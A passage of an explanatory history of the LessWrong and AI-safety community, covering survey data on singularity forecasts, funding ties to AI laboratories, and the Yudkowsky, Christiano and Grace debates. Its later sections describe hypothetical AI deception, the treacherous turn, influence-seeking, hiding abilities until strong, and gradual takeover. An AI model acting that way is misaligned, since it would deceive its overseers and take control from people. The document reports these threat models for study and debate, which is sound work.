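| 2011 | 1,090 | 2080 (2050–2150) | 17.8% | 16.5% | 80% |
| 2012 | 1,195 | Not published | 23% | 13.5% | 80% |
| 2013 | 1,636 | 2089 (2060–2150) | 22.8% | 14.2% | 80% |
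| 2014 | 1,503 | 2090 (2060–2150) | 20.6% | 16.2% | 80% |

In each of four surveys, the median reader gave a 20 per cent chance that a catastrophe, from any cause, would kill more than 90 per cent of humanity before 2100. Asked which disaster was most likely, readers chose unfriendly AI second most often in 2011 and 2014, and third most often, behind environmental collapse, in 2012 and 2013.

Some members were surprised by how few survey respondents considered AI the most worrying risk. One pointed out in 2011 that only 16.5 per cent did, although 38.5 per cent had read at least three-quarters of the Sequences, and wondered whether the Singularity Institute had explained itself badly. Another replied that if 83.5 per cent had chosen AI, people would have called it groupthink.

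The deadline of 2100 explains part of the result. In 2014, a quarter of those who gave a date for the singularity put it at 2150 or later, too late to cause a disaster before the deadline. The question also left out disasters that ruin the future without killing nine-tenths of the population, such as a permanent tyranny. A respondent could therefore believe that AI was the greatest long-term danger to humanity and still correctly answer "pandemic".

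More committed members held views closer to Yudkowsky's. A commenter on *2011 Survey Results* combined karma, time in the community and share of the Sequences read into one measure of commitment for 822 respondents. Those who scored high expected the singularity sooner, thought a catastrophe more likely, and more often named AI as the greatest risk. The essays may have persuaded them, or people who already agreed may have kept reading. In 2013, time spent in the community predicted nothing interesting about members' beliefs, which counts against the idea that membership alone changed their minds.

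The 2014 figures suggest that readers adopted some of Yudkowsky's opinions together. People who approved of MIRI's mission were also more likely to believe the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, which he had defended in the Sequences and which has nothing to do with AI. But the correlation was 0.26, so each belief accounts for only about 7 per cent of the variation in the other. Respondents rated MIRI's mission 3.9 out of 5 on average, but at least three-quarters of those who reported their donations had given nothing to MIRI or the Center for Applied Rationality.

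Alexander also thought it odd that people who agreed with the Sequences seemed less worried about global catastrophe than others. He had probably read the variable backwards. In 2011 and 2012, respondents estimated the chance of getting through the century without a catastrophe, and the 2014 answers have the same quartiles as the 2012 answers. If respondents estimated the same thing in 2014, MIRI's supporters were slightly more worried than other readers.

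LessWrong readers later came to expect the singularity much sooner. An EA Forum post, *Quick Polls on AI Timelines*, quotes LessWrong medians of 2030 for AGI and 2040 for the singularity, apparently from a 2023 survey, but gives no sample size. The median forecast for the singularity fell from 76 years away in 2014 to 17 in 2023. When EA Forum users answered similar questions in 2025, their medians were 2035 for AGI and 2038.5 for the singularity, and about 15 per cent expected AGI by 2030.

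The gaps between these pairs of median dates, ten years on LessWrong and three and a half on the EA Forum, shouldn't be read as forecasts of takeoff speed, because the person who gave the median answer to one question may not have given the median answer to the other. The EA Forum poll also asked when the world would "get crazy", for example through mass unemployment or widespread unrest. The median date for this was about a year after the median date for AGI, but when the organiser matched each person's two answers, the typical gap was about three years.

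The early surveys don't support the criticism, often made of singularity forecasts, that people predict it just in time to save themselves. Half the respondents in 2011 were 25 or younger, and a 25-year-old could expect to live for about 52 more years, until 2063. The respondents' median date was 2080, 17 years later. A few replied that they hoped to live longer than the tables predict, but people seeking comfort would still be unlikely to choose a date so far past their life expectancy. A date of 2040 does fall within most readers' lifetimes, but so would any honest forecast from someone impressed by recent AI.

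### How far to trust the answers

Respondents to the LessWrong surveys chose to take part after seeing a link on the site, so they were not a random sample of rationalists. In 2016, half of them spent about 40 minutes or longer on the survey. The 2012 survey reached about 600 people who had ever commented, although a member had counted 1,390 accounts with at least ten comments each. The 2016 respondents were 84 per cent male, with a median age of 26, and 54 per cent lived in the United States. Only 3.5 per cent worked in AI, so the surveys mostly record what interested programmers and students thought.

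Alexander noted that most of the 2011 results were within two percentage points of those of 2009, although the sample was more than six times as large. He took this as a sign that he was measuring a settled rationalist opinion. A commenter objected that the newcomers weren't independent of the old members, because they had come through the same blogs and read the same essays. A bias in the first group could therefore reappear in the second. The agreement shows that chance had little effect on the averages, but it doesn't rule out a bias common to both samples.

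For years the date question did not define "singularity", and respondents in 2016 asked for a definition. It was also unclear how people should answer if they doubted the singularity would ever happen. Suppose someone gives it a 60 per cent chance of ever happening and, if it does, thinks every year from 2020 to 2120 equally likely. That person could answer either 2070, the middle date assuming the singularity happens, or about 2103, five-sixths of the way through the period, when the overall chance that it has happened reaches 50 per cent.

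A later version of the question asked for a date assuming that the event happens. The change from 2067 to 2080 came before that version, so it could partly reflect how people read the question. It could also reflect who answered, since only about 170 people took part in 2009.

In 2014, 326 of the 1,503 survey respondents left the question about the singularity's date blank. At least some of them probably meant "never", since the 2011 form had said that a blank would count that way. If all 326 meant that, the median for the whole group would fall between 2090 and 2150. Published medians therefore make the forum look more confident of a singularity than it was.

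Alexander tested for *anchoring*, the tendency of people's estimates to move towards a number they have just seen. In 2011 the question about surviving until 2100 came before the one about the singularity. He changed the order after 104 responses and found no significant difference between the two groups. If anything, the dates had moved in the opposite direction from what anchoring predicts.

The test was too weak to be conclusive because answers to the date question varied so much. Their standard deviation was 226 years in 2013, even after Alexander had removed the absurd ones. If they varied as much in 2011, comparing 104 people with 986 would give a standard error of 226 × √(1/104 + 1/986), or about 23 years, so a shift smaller than about 46 years would usually have looked like chance. Readers also noticed that many answers were exactly 2100, which could be due to anchoring or just to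 people rounding a vague guess.

The EA Forum poll had a stronger anchor built in. Users chose from a scale of 21 options, from 2026 to "never", with 2050 in the middle. One user objected that he had no better way to choose a median year than a random number generator, which gave him 2158 and then 2083. But he was sure that the chance of AGI by 2035 was far below one in 10,000. The organiser suspected that people who worked on AI were more likely to vote and expected AGI sooner than other effective altruists did.

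The surveys also tested whether readers' confidence matched their accuracy. In 2011 readers guessed the year Newton published his *Principia* and gave their confidence that they were close. On average they were 34 per cent confident, and 42 per cent of them were right. In 2012 they guessed when Thomas Bayes was born, and those who were about 50 per cent sure were right only 17 per cent of the time. People with at least two years in the community and 100 karma did no better. Each result depends on one question, and a single surprising answer can make everyone look overconfident. Even so, the forum, which was founded to teach clear thinking, had little evidence that its members were better than others at judging their own forecasts.

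### People who work on AI risk, and people who build AI

Specialists surveyed in 2009 and 2011 expected AI earlier than LessWrong's readers did. AI Impacts' *AI Timeline Surveys* gives a median forecast for human-level AI of 2040 among 21 people at a 2009 conference on AGI, and 2050 among 35 people at another AI conference in 2011. These specialists were forecasting human-level AI, not the singularity, and people who attend such conferences probably expect it unusually early. Still, the forecasts of LessWrong's readers weren't especially early for the time.

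*“Existential risk from AI” survey results* (Bensinger, 2021) reports a survey that Rob Bensinger of MIRI sent in May 2021 to about 117 people who worked on long-term AI risk. They were at MIRI, OpenAI, DeepMind, Open Philanthropy and two university research centres, or had recently left OpenAI. The first question asked how likely it was that the future would be drastically less valuable than it could have been because humanity had not done enough technical safety research. The second asked how likely the same outcome was because AI systems did not do what the people deploying them intended. Forty-four people replied. The median answer was 20 per cent to the first question and 30 per cent to the second, and the means were about 30 and 40 per cent.

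Individual answers ranged from about 2 per cent on both questions to 98 and 96 per cent. Respondents also disagreed about what they were estimating. One pointed out that "drastically less than it could have been" might describe a wonderful future that fell short of a still better one, and would have given a lower number for the destruction of the world. Another answered 20 per cent to the first question and 90 per cent to the second because they thought technical research was necessary but far from enough. People have often quoted the survey's figures as P(doom), which is not quite what the questions asked for.

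More than 60 per cent of the people Bensinger contacted did not answer, and he warned that people's views might have affected whether they did. Some respondents knew that he worked at MIRI and had followed a forum discussion in which he argued that the risk was high. He also reported that he had been wrong in 2017, when he predicted that at least 80 per cent of safety researchers at five leading organisations would put the risk from unsolved technical problems above 10 per cent. Of the 19 respondents he could check, 11 (58 per cent) did.

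AI researchers in general gave lower figures. In AI Impacts' *2022 AI expert survey results*, their median estimate of the chance that advanced AI would have an "extremely bad" long-run effect, such as human extinction, was 5 per cent, the same as in 2016. But 48 per cent of the researchers put the chance at 10 per cent or more, and 25 per cent put it at zero.

Bensinger's question, which produced the 30 per cent figure, covers more outcomes than the one that produced the 5 per cent, because a future can lose most of its potential value without being extremely bad. The gap therefore doesn't show that people who study the danger fear it six times as much. Both groups are also self-selected, since people rarely spend their careers on a risk they consider negligible, and someone who thinks AI will probably kill everyone has a strong reason not to build it. Neither number can be compared directly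 with the 20 per cent from LessWrong's readers, which includes pandemics and nuclear war but stops at 2100.

AI Impacts also found that wording mattered a lot. In 2022 the median estimate of the chance of extinction, or something similarly bad, from people failing to control AI was 10 per cent, while the median for extinction caused by AI in any way was 5 per cent. Losing control is only one way AI could cause extinction, so the first number should not be higher. Different people answered the two questions, which may explain the discrepancy, but it suggests that a difference between 5 and 10 per cent in such surveys means very little.

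In late 2023 AI Impacts repeated the survey with 2,778 researchers. The median estimate of the chance of human extinction or a similar disaster was again 5 per cent, and between 38 and 51 per cent of respondents, depending on the wording, put the chance at 10 per cent or more. The researchers gave an even chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047, thirteen years earlier than in the 2022 survey. When the question was about machines taking over every occupation, their answer was 2116. An occupation is a collection of tasks, so the two dates ought to be close, but the wording moved them 69 years apart, more than LessWrong's median moved between 2014 and 2023.

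## How blog writing reached funders and AI laboratories, 2010 to 2020

Few of LessWrong's readers worked in AI. The movement's ideas reached the AI laboratories through a small group of people who had money to give, wrote things that founders read, or took jobs there. By 2020 members of this group had helped fund DeepMind and OpenAI, which were openly trying to build the AGI that many of the movement's writers feared.

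### Peter Thiel and DeepMind

In 2006 the Singularity Institute started an annual conference, the Singularity Summit, at Stanford University. Part of the money came from Peter Thiel, a PayPal co-founder and the kind of rich supporter Yudkowsky had hoped for in 2000. Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg both spoke at the 2010 summit. They had just founded DeepMind in London with Mustafa Suleyman to build AGI, a goal that few investors then took seriously.

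According to Business Insider, which drew on the New York Times, Hassabis spent a year preparing to meet Thiel. He knew that Thiel loved chess, so at a party at Thiel's home he talked about the different strengths of the bishop and the knight, which have the same nominal value. Thiel agreed to see the founders the next day and later invested about $2.25 million. LittleSis, a database of connections between powerful people, places the first meeting at the conference instead. Both accounts could be true if Thiel gave the party for the conference's guests. Alton, in *The end is nigh*, says Yudkowsky helped make the introduction.

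Legg already knew the movement's arguments. In a 2011 interview on LessWrong, he called AI his "number 1 risk for this century", estimated a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2028, and put the chance that badly built AI would kill everyone at "maybe 5%, maybe 50%". He was evidently willing to work on AI himself despite the danger.

Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who helped build Skype, took up the cause after reading Yudkowsky's essays. When a LessWrong post described him and Thiel as DeepMind's funders, he replied that he had missed the first investment round, joined the next two, and ended up with about 1 per cent of the company. Google paid a reported £400 million for DeepMind in 2014, so his share would have been worth roughly £4 million. LittleSis also lists Elon Musk and the venture firm Horizons Ventures among DeepMind's owners. The summit helped DeepMind get its first large investment,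 but most of its later money came from other sources.

### What *Superintelligence* took from the blogs

Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* came out in July 2014. Its argument that advanced AI could be dangerous rests on the orthogonality thesis and instrumental convergence, and would have been familiar to readers of the Sequences. Bostrom described how an AI could behave well while it is weak, then openly pursue its goal once it is strong, which he called the "treacherous turn". Yudkowsky and colleagues had raised this possibility in 2010. Bostrom also discussed Coherent Extrapolated Volition at length as a candidate goal for an AI, and his chapter on a world of many competing AIs relies heavily on Hanson's work on brain emulations.

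Ideas had also passed from Bostrom to the bloggers. He had argued with Hanson and Yudkowsky on mailing lists in the 1990s, had written about the paperclip machine before the blogs existed, and directed the Oxford institute that sponsored Overcoming Bias when it began. He and the bloggers had developed much of the case together. *Superintelligence* presented it with definitions and references, under the name of a university press, for readers who would not have read a self-taught writer's blog.

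Bostrom also restated the takeoff debate in a form that makes the disagreement easier to locate:

rate of improvement in intelligence = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the amount of skilled effort going into the system, and recalcitrance is how strongly the system resists improvement. If the AI does all the work on itself, optimisation power can be taken to rise in proportion to its intelligence, *I*. If recalcitrance stays constant, the rate of improvement is then proportional to *I* and growth is exponential. If recalcitrance falls in proportion to 1/*I*, the rate is proportional to *I*², and intelligence reaches infinity in a finite time, as in Yudkowsky's equation. In these terms, Hanson's objection that progress needs thousands of small insights from many people is a claim that recalcitrance is high for any small team. Bostrom thought a slow takeoff was the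 least likely kind, but nobody had measured recalcitrance, so the formula was not enough to show whether he was right.

The book quickly reached people who could act on it. In August 2014 Musk recommended it on Twitter and called AI "potentially more dangerous than nukes". The following January he gave $10 million for safety research to the Future of Life Institute, which Tallinn had co-founded. In February 2015 Sam Altman, then head of the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, and called Bostrom's book the best thing he had seen on the subject. In a second post he thanked readers of his drafts, including Holden Karnofsky, Luke Muehlhauser and Dario Amodei, an AI researcher who later co-founded Anthropic. That December Altman, Musk and others announced OpenAI.

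### "Meditations on Moloch"

Scott Alexander published "Meditations on Moloch" on Slate Star Codex at the end of that July. In Allen Ginsberg's poem *Howl*, Moloch, a god who demands child sacrifice, stands for everything inhuman in modern life. Alexander used the name for competition that makes everyone worse off even though nobody wants that.

One of his examples is a lake with a thousand fish farms. In clean water each farm would earn $1,000 a month, but each farm's waste costs every farm on the lake $1 a month. A filter costs $300 a month to run, so if everyone uses one, each farm earns $700. But an owner who switches his filter off saves $300 and loses only $1 from his own waste, so he gains $299 whatever the others do. If every owner switches his filter off for this reason, none of them earns anything.

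Alexander argued that whenever people compete for something and can get more of it by giving up something else they value, those who make the sacrifice get ahead, and the rest must copy them or drop out. Once everyone has copied them, nobody is ahead and the sacrificed value is gone. He applied this to arms races, to early farmers who ate worse than foragers but outnumbered them, and to scientists who need striking results to keep their jobs.

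In "Meditations on Moloch" (2014), Scott Alexander argued that people still have leisure, art and love because competition has always had limits. Sometimes there are resources to spare, and human bodies can only work so hard. Firms usually have to please their customers, and people can agree on rules and enforce them. He expected technology to weaken these limits. If employers could copy digital minds, for instance, the minds that gave up everything except work would soon outnumber the others. He borrowed Nick Bostrom's phrase for the result, "a Disneyland with no children", meaning an economy full of marvels with nobody left to enjoy them.

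On this view, only something strong enough to end the competition everywhere can protect what people value. Alexander did not think humans could do this. He expected a superintelligence to take control of the world eventually, and concluded that people should make sure it shared their values. His essay gave readers who feared superintelligence a reason to want one that shared human values, which he called a Gardener.

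The fish farmers' trap depends on nobody enforcing the rules. A $300 monthly fine for running without a filter would remove the gain from switching it off. Governments did something similar when they agreed in 1987 to phase out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. Alexander accepted that coordination often works, but he claimed that over a long enough future it will fail somewhere, and that the failure may be permanent. That claim is hard to test, and his solution carries a similar risk because a Gardener with slightly wrong values would also be permanent.

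AI laboratories are in the same position as the fish farmers if each cuts back on safety because it expects its rivals to. A reader might conclude that governments must stop the race, or that someone with good values must win it. The founders of OpenAI and Anthropic chose something closer to the second conclusion.

Alexander also wrote plainer introductions. In "AI Researchers on AI Risk" (2015), he listed prominent researchers who took the danger seriously, to answer journalists who said only outsiders did. His "Superintelligence FAQ" (2016) went through common objections one by one. In one example, a machine whose only goal is to end cancer finds that the easiest method is to launch nuclear missiles and kill everyone who might get it.

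### Where the money went

In 2012 Karnofsky advised people not to give to the Singularity Institute, but he later became the movement's most important grant-maker. He led Open Philanthropy, whose money came mainly from Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. The table lists some of the main grants and investments.

| Date | Source | Recipient | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 2010 | Peter Thiel | DeepMind | About $2.25 million |
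| 2015 | Elon Musk | Future of Life Institute | $10 million |
| 2016 | Open Philanthropy | MIRI | $0.5 million |
| 2017 | Open Philanthropy | OpenAI | $30 million over three years |
| 2017 | Open Philanthropy | MIRI | $3.75 million over three years |
| 2019 | Open Philanthropy | MIRI | About $2.1 million over two years |
| 2020 | Open Philanthropy | MIRI | $7.7 million over two years |
| 2021 | Tallinn and other investors | Anthropic | $124 million |

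Open Philanthropy kept its first grant to MIRI small because its reviewers were unimpressed by the research they read. It compared that research to what an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. Open Philanthropy gave MIRI about $14 million across four grants, less than half of what it gave OpenAI in a single grant.

Open Philanthropy said it expected the main benefit of the OpenAI grant to come from the partnership, which gave Karnofsky a seat on OpenAI's board. It also disclosed that he shared a house with Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, who both worked at OpenAI, and was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. In 2021 the Amodeis left with several colleagues and founded Anthropic. Tallinn led its first investment round, and Moskovitz took part.

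### Jobs and a forum for research

Some of the movement's writers joined AI laboratories. Christiano, who had written about AI safety on LessWrong as a student, joined OpenAI in 2017. Victoria Krakovna, another co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, had joined DeepMind in 2016. Evan Hubinger later moved from MIRI to Anthropic.

LessWrong's team opened the Alignment Forum for researchers in 2018. Approved members could post there, and their posts also appeared on LessWrong, where anyone with an account could comment. The forum launched with three long series of posts. Christiano's series described a plan for using weaker AIs to help people supervise stronger ones, MIRI researchers wrote about machines that have to reason about a world they are part of, and the third series covered how an AI might learn what people value. A laboratory employee could publish an unfinished idea on the forum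 and get a reply from MIRI the same day, without waiting for a journal.

The speed of blog publishing had a drawback. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* suggests that safety researchers escaped academia's baggage by building their own intellectual world, but perhaps lost some of academia's strengths. One such strength is review by anonymous readers with no friends in the field. Forum commenters can be just as harsh, but they mostly share the author's assumptions.

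### What Ahmed and colleagues found

Ahmed, Jaźwińska, Ahlawat and colleagues (2024) studied this network from outside in *Field-Building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety*, asking how its members build and maintain it. On *Episode 101* of the podcast Overthink, Shazeda Ahmed said that the researchers started in 2022 with the FTX Future Fund, the charity of the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried, and looked at who did the work it paid for. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, describes the study as an ethnography based on observing forums, forecasting platforms and prize competitions.

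The study's central term is "epistemic community", a group with shared values and shared methods of producing knowledge. Ahmed and colleagues identify four mechanisms that sustain this one:

- Web forums and career advice, which bring in newcomers
- Forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive
- Safety research
- Prize competitions

They imagine a computer science student who joins a reading group, finds the forums, decides to work on AI risk, and takes a job building language models. In her spare time she reads forum papers on making these models safer.

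A forecast that AGI is near can make safety research seem urgent, which helps recruit more people, who then make and discuss more forecasts. Ahmed told Overthink that the members she studied came mostly from a few technical subjects and philosophy, and had read the same few books, including *Superintelligence*. They built on each other's forum posts very quickly and without peer review. But she found most of the people she interviewed earnest, and not all of them were effective altruists.

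Navaie sees the study as a warning about monoculture. When people share a vocabulary and judge whom to trust by reputation, a mistaken assumption can spread because nobody is in a position to notice it. His own evidence bears only slightly on this. Of ten alignment papers he checked, nine discussed their limitations and none cited an independent replication, audit or outside test of its main claim. He coded all ten himself, and they came from the whole field of alignment, so the forums may not be responsible for the lack of independent checks.

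The study by Ahmed and colleagues shows how ideas and people circulate, mostly as of 2022. It does not measure how much they changed the laboratories' behavior. Later writers sometimes claim more than the study does. For example, Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* cites it when describing a culture that "drives much of today's research", whereas Ahmed and colleagues wrote that the community's claims were gaining influence.

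### Did the warnings speed AI up?

On 3 February 2023 Altman wrote that Yudkowsky had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else". He said that Yudkowsky had got many people interested in AGI, helped DeepMind get funded, and been "critical in the decision to start openai" (post reproduced in Smoking Robot, 2023). Altman added that Yudkowsky might one day deserve the Nobel Peace Prize for this. Farrell (2025), in *The Same Old Fantasies Behind AI and New Technology*, drops the qualification and reports that Altman thinks Yudkowsky deserves a Nobel.

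Altman was teasing a man who had been attacking his company, so the post is weak evidence on its own. His 2015 blog posts are stronger evidence because he wrote them before OpenAI existed, when he had no argument to win. They show that he was thinking about warnings of superintelligence when he decided to start a laboratory. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* goes a little further, saying that the "doomer" canon inspired him to found OpenAI.

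Whether the warnings sped AI up also depends on what would have happened without them. Legg and Hassabis wanted to build AGI before they met Thiel, and another investor might have backed them a year later. The advances that made modern AI possible owed little to the blogs. Academics in Toronto showed in 2012 how well large neural networks could recognise images, and researchers at Google published the design behind today's language models in 2017. Transformer points out that a university could have afforded to train the first GPT, which OpenAI released in 2018, so someone else might soon have done it. The case that the movement hastened AI is strongest for what OpenAI did next. It spent far more on larger versions than any university could, and its success drew competitors into the same race.

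Christiano and other researchers who set out to make AI safer also made it much easier to sell. In 2017 he and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind, including Amodei and Legg, trained AIs on human preferences. People watched pairs of short video clips and chose the better one, and a second model learned to predict their choices and rewarded the AI accordingly. With about 900 such choices, a simulated robot learned to do a backflip. OpenAI later used the same method to turn a language model that only continued text into ChatGPT, which answers questions and became very popular. Christiano has argued that others would have found the method anyway and that its effect on the speed of progress was modest, and he may be right on both points.

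LessWrong readers disagree about whether warnings about AGI sped up its development. In comments on *The Toxoplasma of AGI Doom and Capabilities*, one reader asked for evidence and said that most advances seemed to come from people who barely understood the warnings, but thought that OpenAI had sped things up. Another argued that market forces would produce AGI sooner or later, so the choice was between AGI with a warning and AGI without one. That argument leaves out timing. If safety research needs twenty years, a warning that brings AGI forward by five may do more harm than good.

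Yudkowsky has written that OpenAI's launch "trashed humanity's chances of survival", and he now campaigns for a worldwide halt to AI development. If he is right, his part in inspiring OpenAI may matter more than anything else he has done. Others in the movement would rather AGI were built by people who worry about it than by companies that never have. The founders reasoned the same way, and this resembles the argument about careless rivals that Yudkowsky rejected in 2008. The outcome they wanted to avoid has partly come about anyway, since Google owns DeepMind and Microsoft became OpenAI's largest backer.

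These doubts are fairly common among specialists. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) reports interviews with 17 experts, some of whom said that supporting the leading AGI companies was one of the movement's mistakes.

### Influence and control

Some critics think the laboratories grew out of the movement. In an interview with Hendrix (2024) in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, the philosopher Émile Torres, who spent ten years in the movement, said that DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic all "emerged directly" from a group of futurist ideologies including transhumanism, rationalism and effective altruism. Torres added that without these ideologies almost nobody would be talking about AGI now.

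This is partly right about origins, but the group is so broad that it includes Kurzweil, whose optimism Yudkowsky had come to reject. A founder who became interested in AGI through Kurzweil is therefore not evidence of LessWrong's influence. A company's origin also doesn't determine who runs it later. Thiel, who paid for the summits, now calls the pessimists "black-pilled and Luddite", according to the Washington Free Beacon's *Sam Altman Has Some Unfinished Business*.

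Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million and received one seat on its board. Microsoft invested $1 billion in 2019. The clearest test of the effective altruism movement's influence at OpenAI came in November 2023, when four of the company's six directors, two of them with ties to the movement, dismissed Altman as chief executive. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave, Microsoft offered to hire them, and Altman was back within five days.

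## Language models and the split between pessimists and optimists

The product that made OpenAI famous was a language model, a program that learns by predicting the next word in a vast amount of human writing. Yudkowsky's arguments of 2004 to 2009 were mostly about machines that had been given a written goal or had learned one from a crude signal such as smiles. To predict what people write, a language model has to learn a great deal about what they want, fear and mean. If someone asks ChatGPT how to get their mother out of a burning building, it will tell them to call the fire brigade and won't propose blowing up the gas main, even though nobody gave it a list of rescues to avoid.

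Optimists concluded that a machine might learn decent values much as it learns grammar. Pessimists answered that a machine can know what people value without caring about it, and that good behaviour in a weak system is poor evidence of how a strong one will behave. The pessimists had published their fullest case before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022.

### No second try

Yudkowsky posted "Death with Dignity" on LessWrong on 1 April 2022. The title, which announced this as MIRI's new strategy, was an April Fool's joke, but the pessimism was sincere. He thought humanity would almost certainly fail to solve alignment, and he advised people to work on improving whatever chance remained and to measure success by the logarithm of the odds of survival. On that scale, raising a 50 per cent chance to 67 per cent counts as much as raising a chance of one in 10,000 to about two in 10,000, because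 both double the odds. Someone who thinks the situation nearly hopeless can therefore still tell useful work from useless work. He also hoped to keep people from betting everything on one comforting assumption, or doing something unethical out of desperation.

Many readers disliked the mood. *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs* argues that even someone who accepts the forecast and the scale may find "dying with dignity" too depressing a slogan to work under. *On deference and Yudkowsky's AI risk estimates* challenges the forecast itself. It responds to repeated claims that Yudkowsky had an exceptional record of predicting technology, and finds that his older predictions had turned out wrong or looked overconfident. That is a good reason not to take his word for the forecast, but his arguments still need an answer.

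Yudkowsky set out his reasons for pessimism in June 2022 in *AGI Ruin*, a list of more than forty points. He said he would accept an AI that did some enormous job with less than a 50 per cent chance of killing more than a billion people. He also thought alignment was possible. If people had a textbook from a hundred years in the future, he wrote, they could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months. The textbook would help because the simple methods that work are often the last ones found. For decades, for example, most neural networks used a complicated function, the sigmoid, to pass signals between layers, until researchers discovered that max(*x*, 0), which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero, works much better.

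Researchers found that out by trying things and failing. Yudkowsky's central claim is that they cannot do the same with an AI able to kill everyone, because nobody would survive the first serious failure to learn from it. In his view, they can experiment on weaker systems, but they eventually have to run a dangerous one, and what they have learned must work on that "first critical try".

In his view, building only weak systems does not help, because about two years after the leading project can destroy the world, five others will be able to as well. The leading project therefore has to use its AI for a pivotal act that stops the others. His example was burning all the GPUs, the chips that AI runs on, which he meant as a measure of the power required, not as a plan. He argued that any AI strong enough to do this would also be dangerous.

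Two further claims explain why Yudkowsky expected the critical try to fail. The first is that training does not put the trainer's goal into the machine. Training adjusts the numbers in a network until its outputs score well, and many different goals can lead to such outputs. His evidence is human evolution, which selected our ancestors only for leaving descendants but produced people who want food, sex and company, and who use contraception.

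The other is that abilities carry over to new situations better than good goals do. Training corrects an AI's false beliefs about the world because they lead to failed predictions, but it doesn't correct a wrong goal that matches the right one in every test. The tests also have to take place where people can survive a failure, so they leave out the most important situation, in which the AI could defeat its makers. An AI that has learned to behave well only because people are watching may first misbehave there. Yudkowsky expected that training against betrayal in a toy version of that situation would produce a local patch that would break once the system became much more intelligent.

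He also had an answer to language models. He argued that words record only the surface of human thought, so a system that learned only to imitate them would either stay weak or have to contain an intelligence of its own that worked out what people would say. In the second case, its thinking might be quite alien even though it wrote like a person.

### Losing control gradually

In *What failure looks like* (March 2019), Paul Christiano had already described a disaster with no single fatal moment. He began by distinguishing goals that are easy to measure from goals that are not. Someone who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many ways of persuading him and keep the ones that work. Trial and error doesn't work for helping Bob decide whether he ought to vote for Alice, because no quick measurement shows whether he chose well. Machine learning makes people much better at achieving the goals that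 are easy to measure.

Christiano then imagined institutions handing more of their work to such systems. A police force that aims to reduce reported crime ends up suppressing complaints and hiding its failures. Companies make profits by manipulating customers and capturing regulators. For a while people notice these problems and choose better measures, but eventually the economy becomes too complicated for them to understand, and they have to let AI choose the measures too. Most people are getting richer, so experts disagree about whether anything is wrong. A country that slows down falls behind its rivals.

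The essay's other danger is AI systems that seek influence. Developers might create one by accident, and it would do well in training because pleasing the developers is a good way to gain influence. If developers then promoted the systems that seemed nicest, they would favor those best at appearing so. Christiano did not know how often influence-seeking would arise. He thought it might be rare if training gave a system roughly the right goal before it was sophisticated enough to scheme, but he found it very plausible that influence-seeking would appear by default.

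Such systems would be useful and apparently harmless for years. People might then lose control during a war or a major cyberattack, when a few automated systems failed, others failed in response, and people could no longer run things without them. Or there might be no visible disaster, and generals might give an order and find that it was not carried out. Christiano said on the podcast AXRP (2021) that once people have delegated their work to something like 100 billion AI workers, they cannot reverse the decision, because nearly all the workers in the world would oppose the reversal.

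Christiano replied to *AGI Ruin* within a month with *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, which lists 19 agreements and 27 disagreements. He agreed that powerful AI had a good chance of permanently taking control from humanity, though he is sometimes counted among the optimists. He thought this might look like a sudden coup, and that the world might become unrecognisable within years or even months of AI first having large effects. He also accepted that training an AI to score well doesn't make it want what its trainers want.

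Christiano's main objection was that Yudkowsky conflated two claims. He agreed that people must get alignment right on the first critical try, but denied that they can learn little from experiments before then. Researchers can build and study small models of alignment failures, including an AI that deceives its trainers. He also expected AI to become useful for alignment research before it could overpower anyone, and thought an AI that hid its abilities while waiting to strike would not survive training, because developers keep selecting for impressive work. On this view, no single pivotal act is needed, because many AI systems, each slightly better than the last, could help make their successors safer.

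Christiano also rejected evolution as an analogy for training because evolution, unlike trainers, had no plan. He preferred to compare training to animal breeding. He thought that if people bred humans for friendliness and willingness to accept correction, they would probably get those traits across the present range of human behaviour, and that careful breeding would keep working far beyond that range before it broke down.

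Much then depends on whether people can check an AI's work. Christiano held that in almost every field, checking a good idea is far easier than having one. This is true of proofs and of computer programs with thorough tests, but it is less clearly true of alignment because, as he noted in a footnote, many harmful actions have no recognisable effects for years. *Thoughts on list of lethalities*, another reply to Yudkowsky, similarly accepts that a highly intelligent system works in very different conditions from a weaker one, but doubts that the change will be abrupt. A later reviewer of Christiano's list wrote that most people working on the problem held views closer to Christiano's than to Yudkowsky's.

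### The case for optimism

Christiano disputed how disaster would happen and how much warning people would get, while Katja Grace asked whether the basic argument for expecting disaster is sound. In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, Grace (2022) reduced that argument to three premises: superhuman AI will pursue goals, achieving those goals would probably be about as bad for people as an empty universe, and AI systems with such goals will be able to take over. She then looked for gaps in each premise.

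She thought "pursuing goals" covered too much. The phrase could describe a thermostat that pushes a room towards 68 degrees Fahrenheit, or a perfect maximiser that would build a mining empire to make the room's temperature slightly more reliable. Many useful systems might lie in between, steering towards a result in familiar circumstances without looking for strange new ways to reach it. If maximisers are as destructive as pessimists believe, customers have a reason to prefer these milder systems. In one future she imagined, customers mostly want systems like GPT, which turn an input into an output, and companies have no trouble building them. Companies have since put great effort into agents that carry out long tasks by themselves, so demand is a weaker safeguard than it would be in that future. Still, an agent that books a flight is far from being a perfect maximiser.

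Grace's answer on bad goals depends most on modern machine learning. People's values differ, so "human values" covers a range, and an AI whose values fall within it may be no worse than a future controlled by a stranger. Yudkowsky had argued that value is fragile because leaving out one component, such as boredom, ruins the result. Grace replied that human faces are fragile in the same way, since a face without a nose looks terrible, yet an AI that has learned from thousands of photographs almost never leaves out the nose, as a child drawing from memory does. Similarly, someone writing down human values from memory might forget boredom, but a machine that learned them from enough examples would probably make small errors of a different kind.

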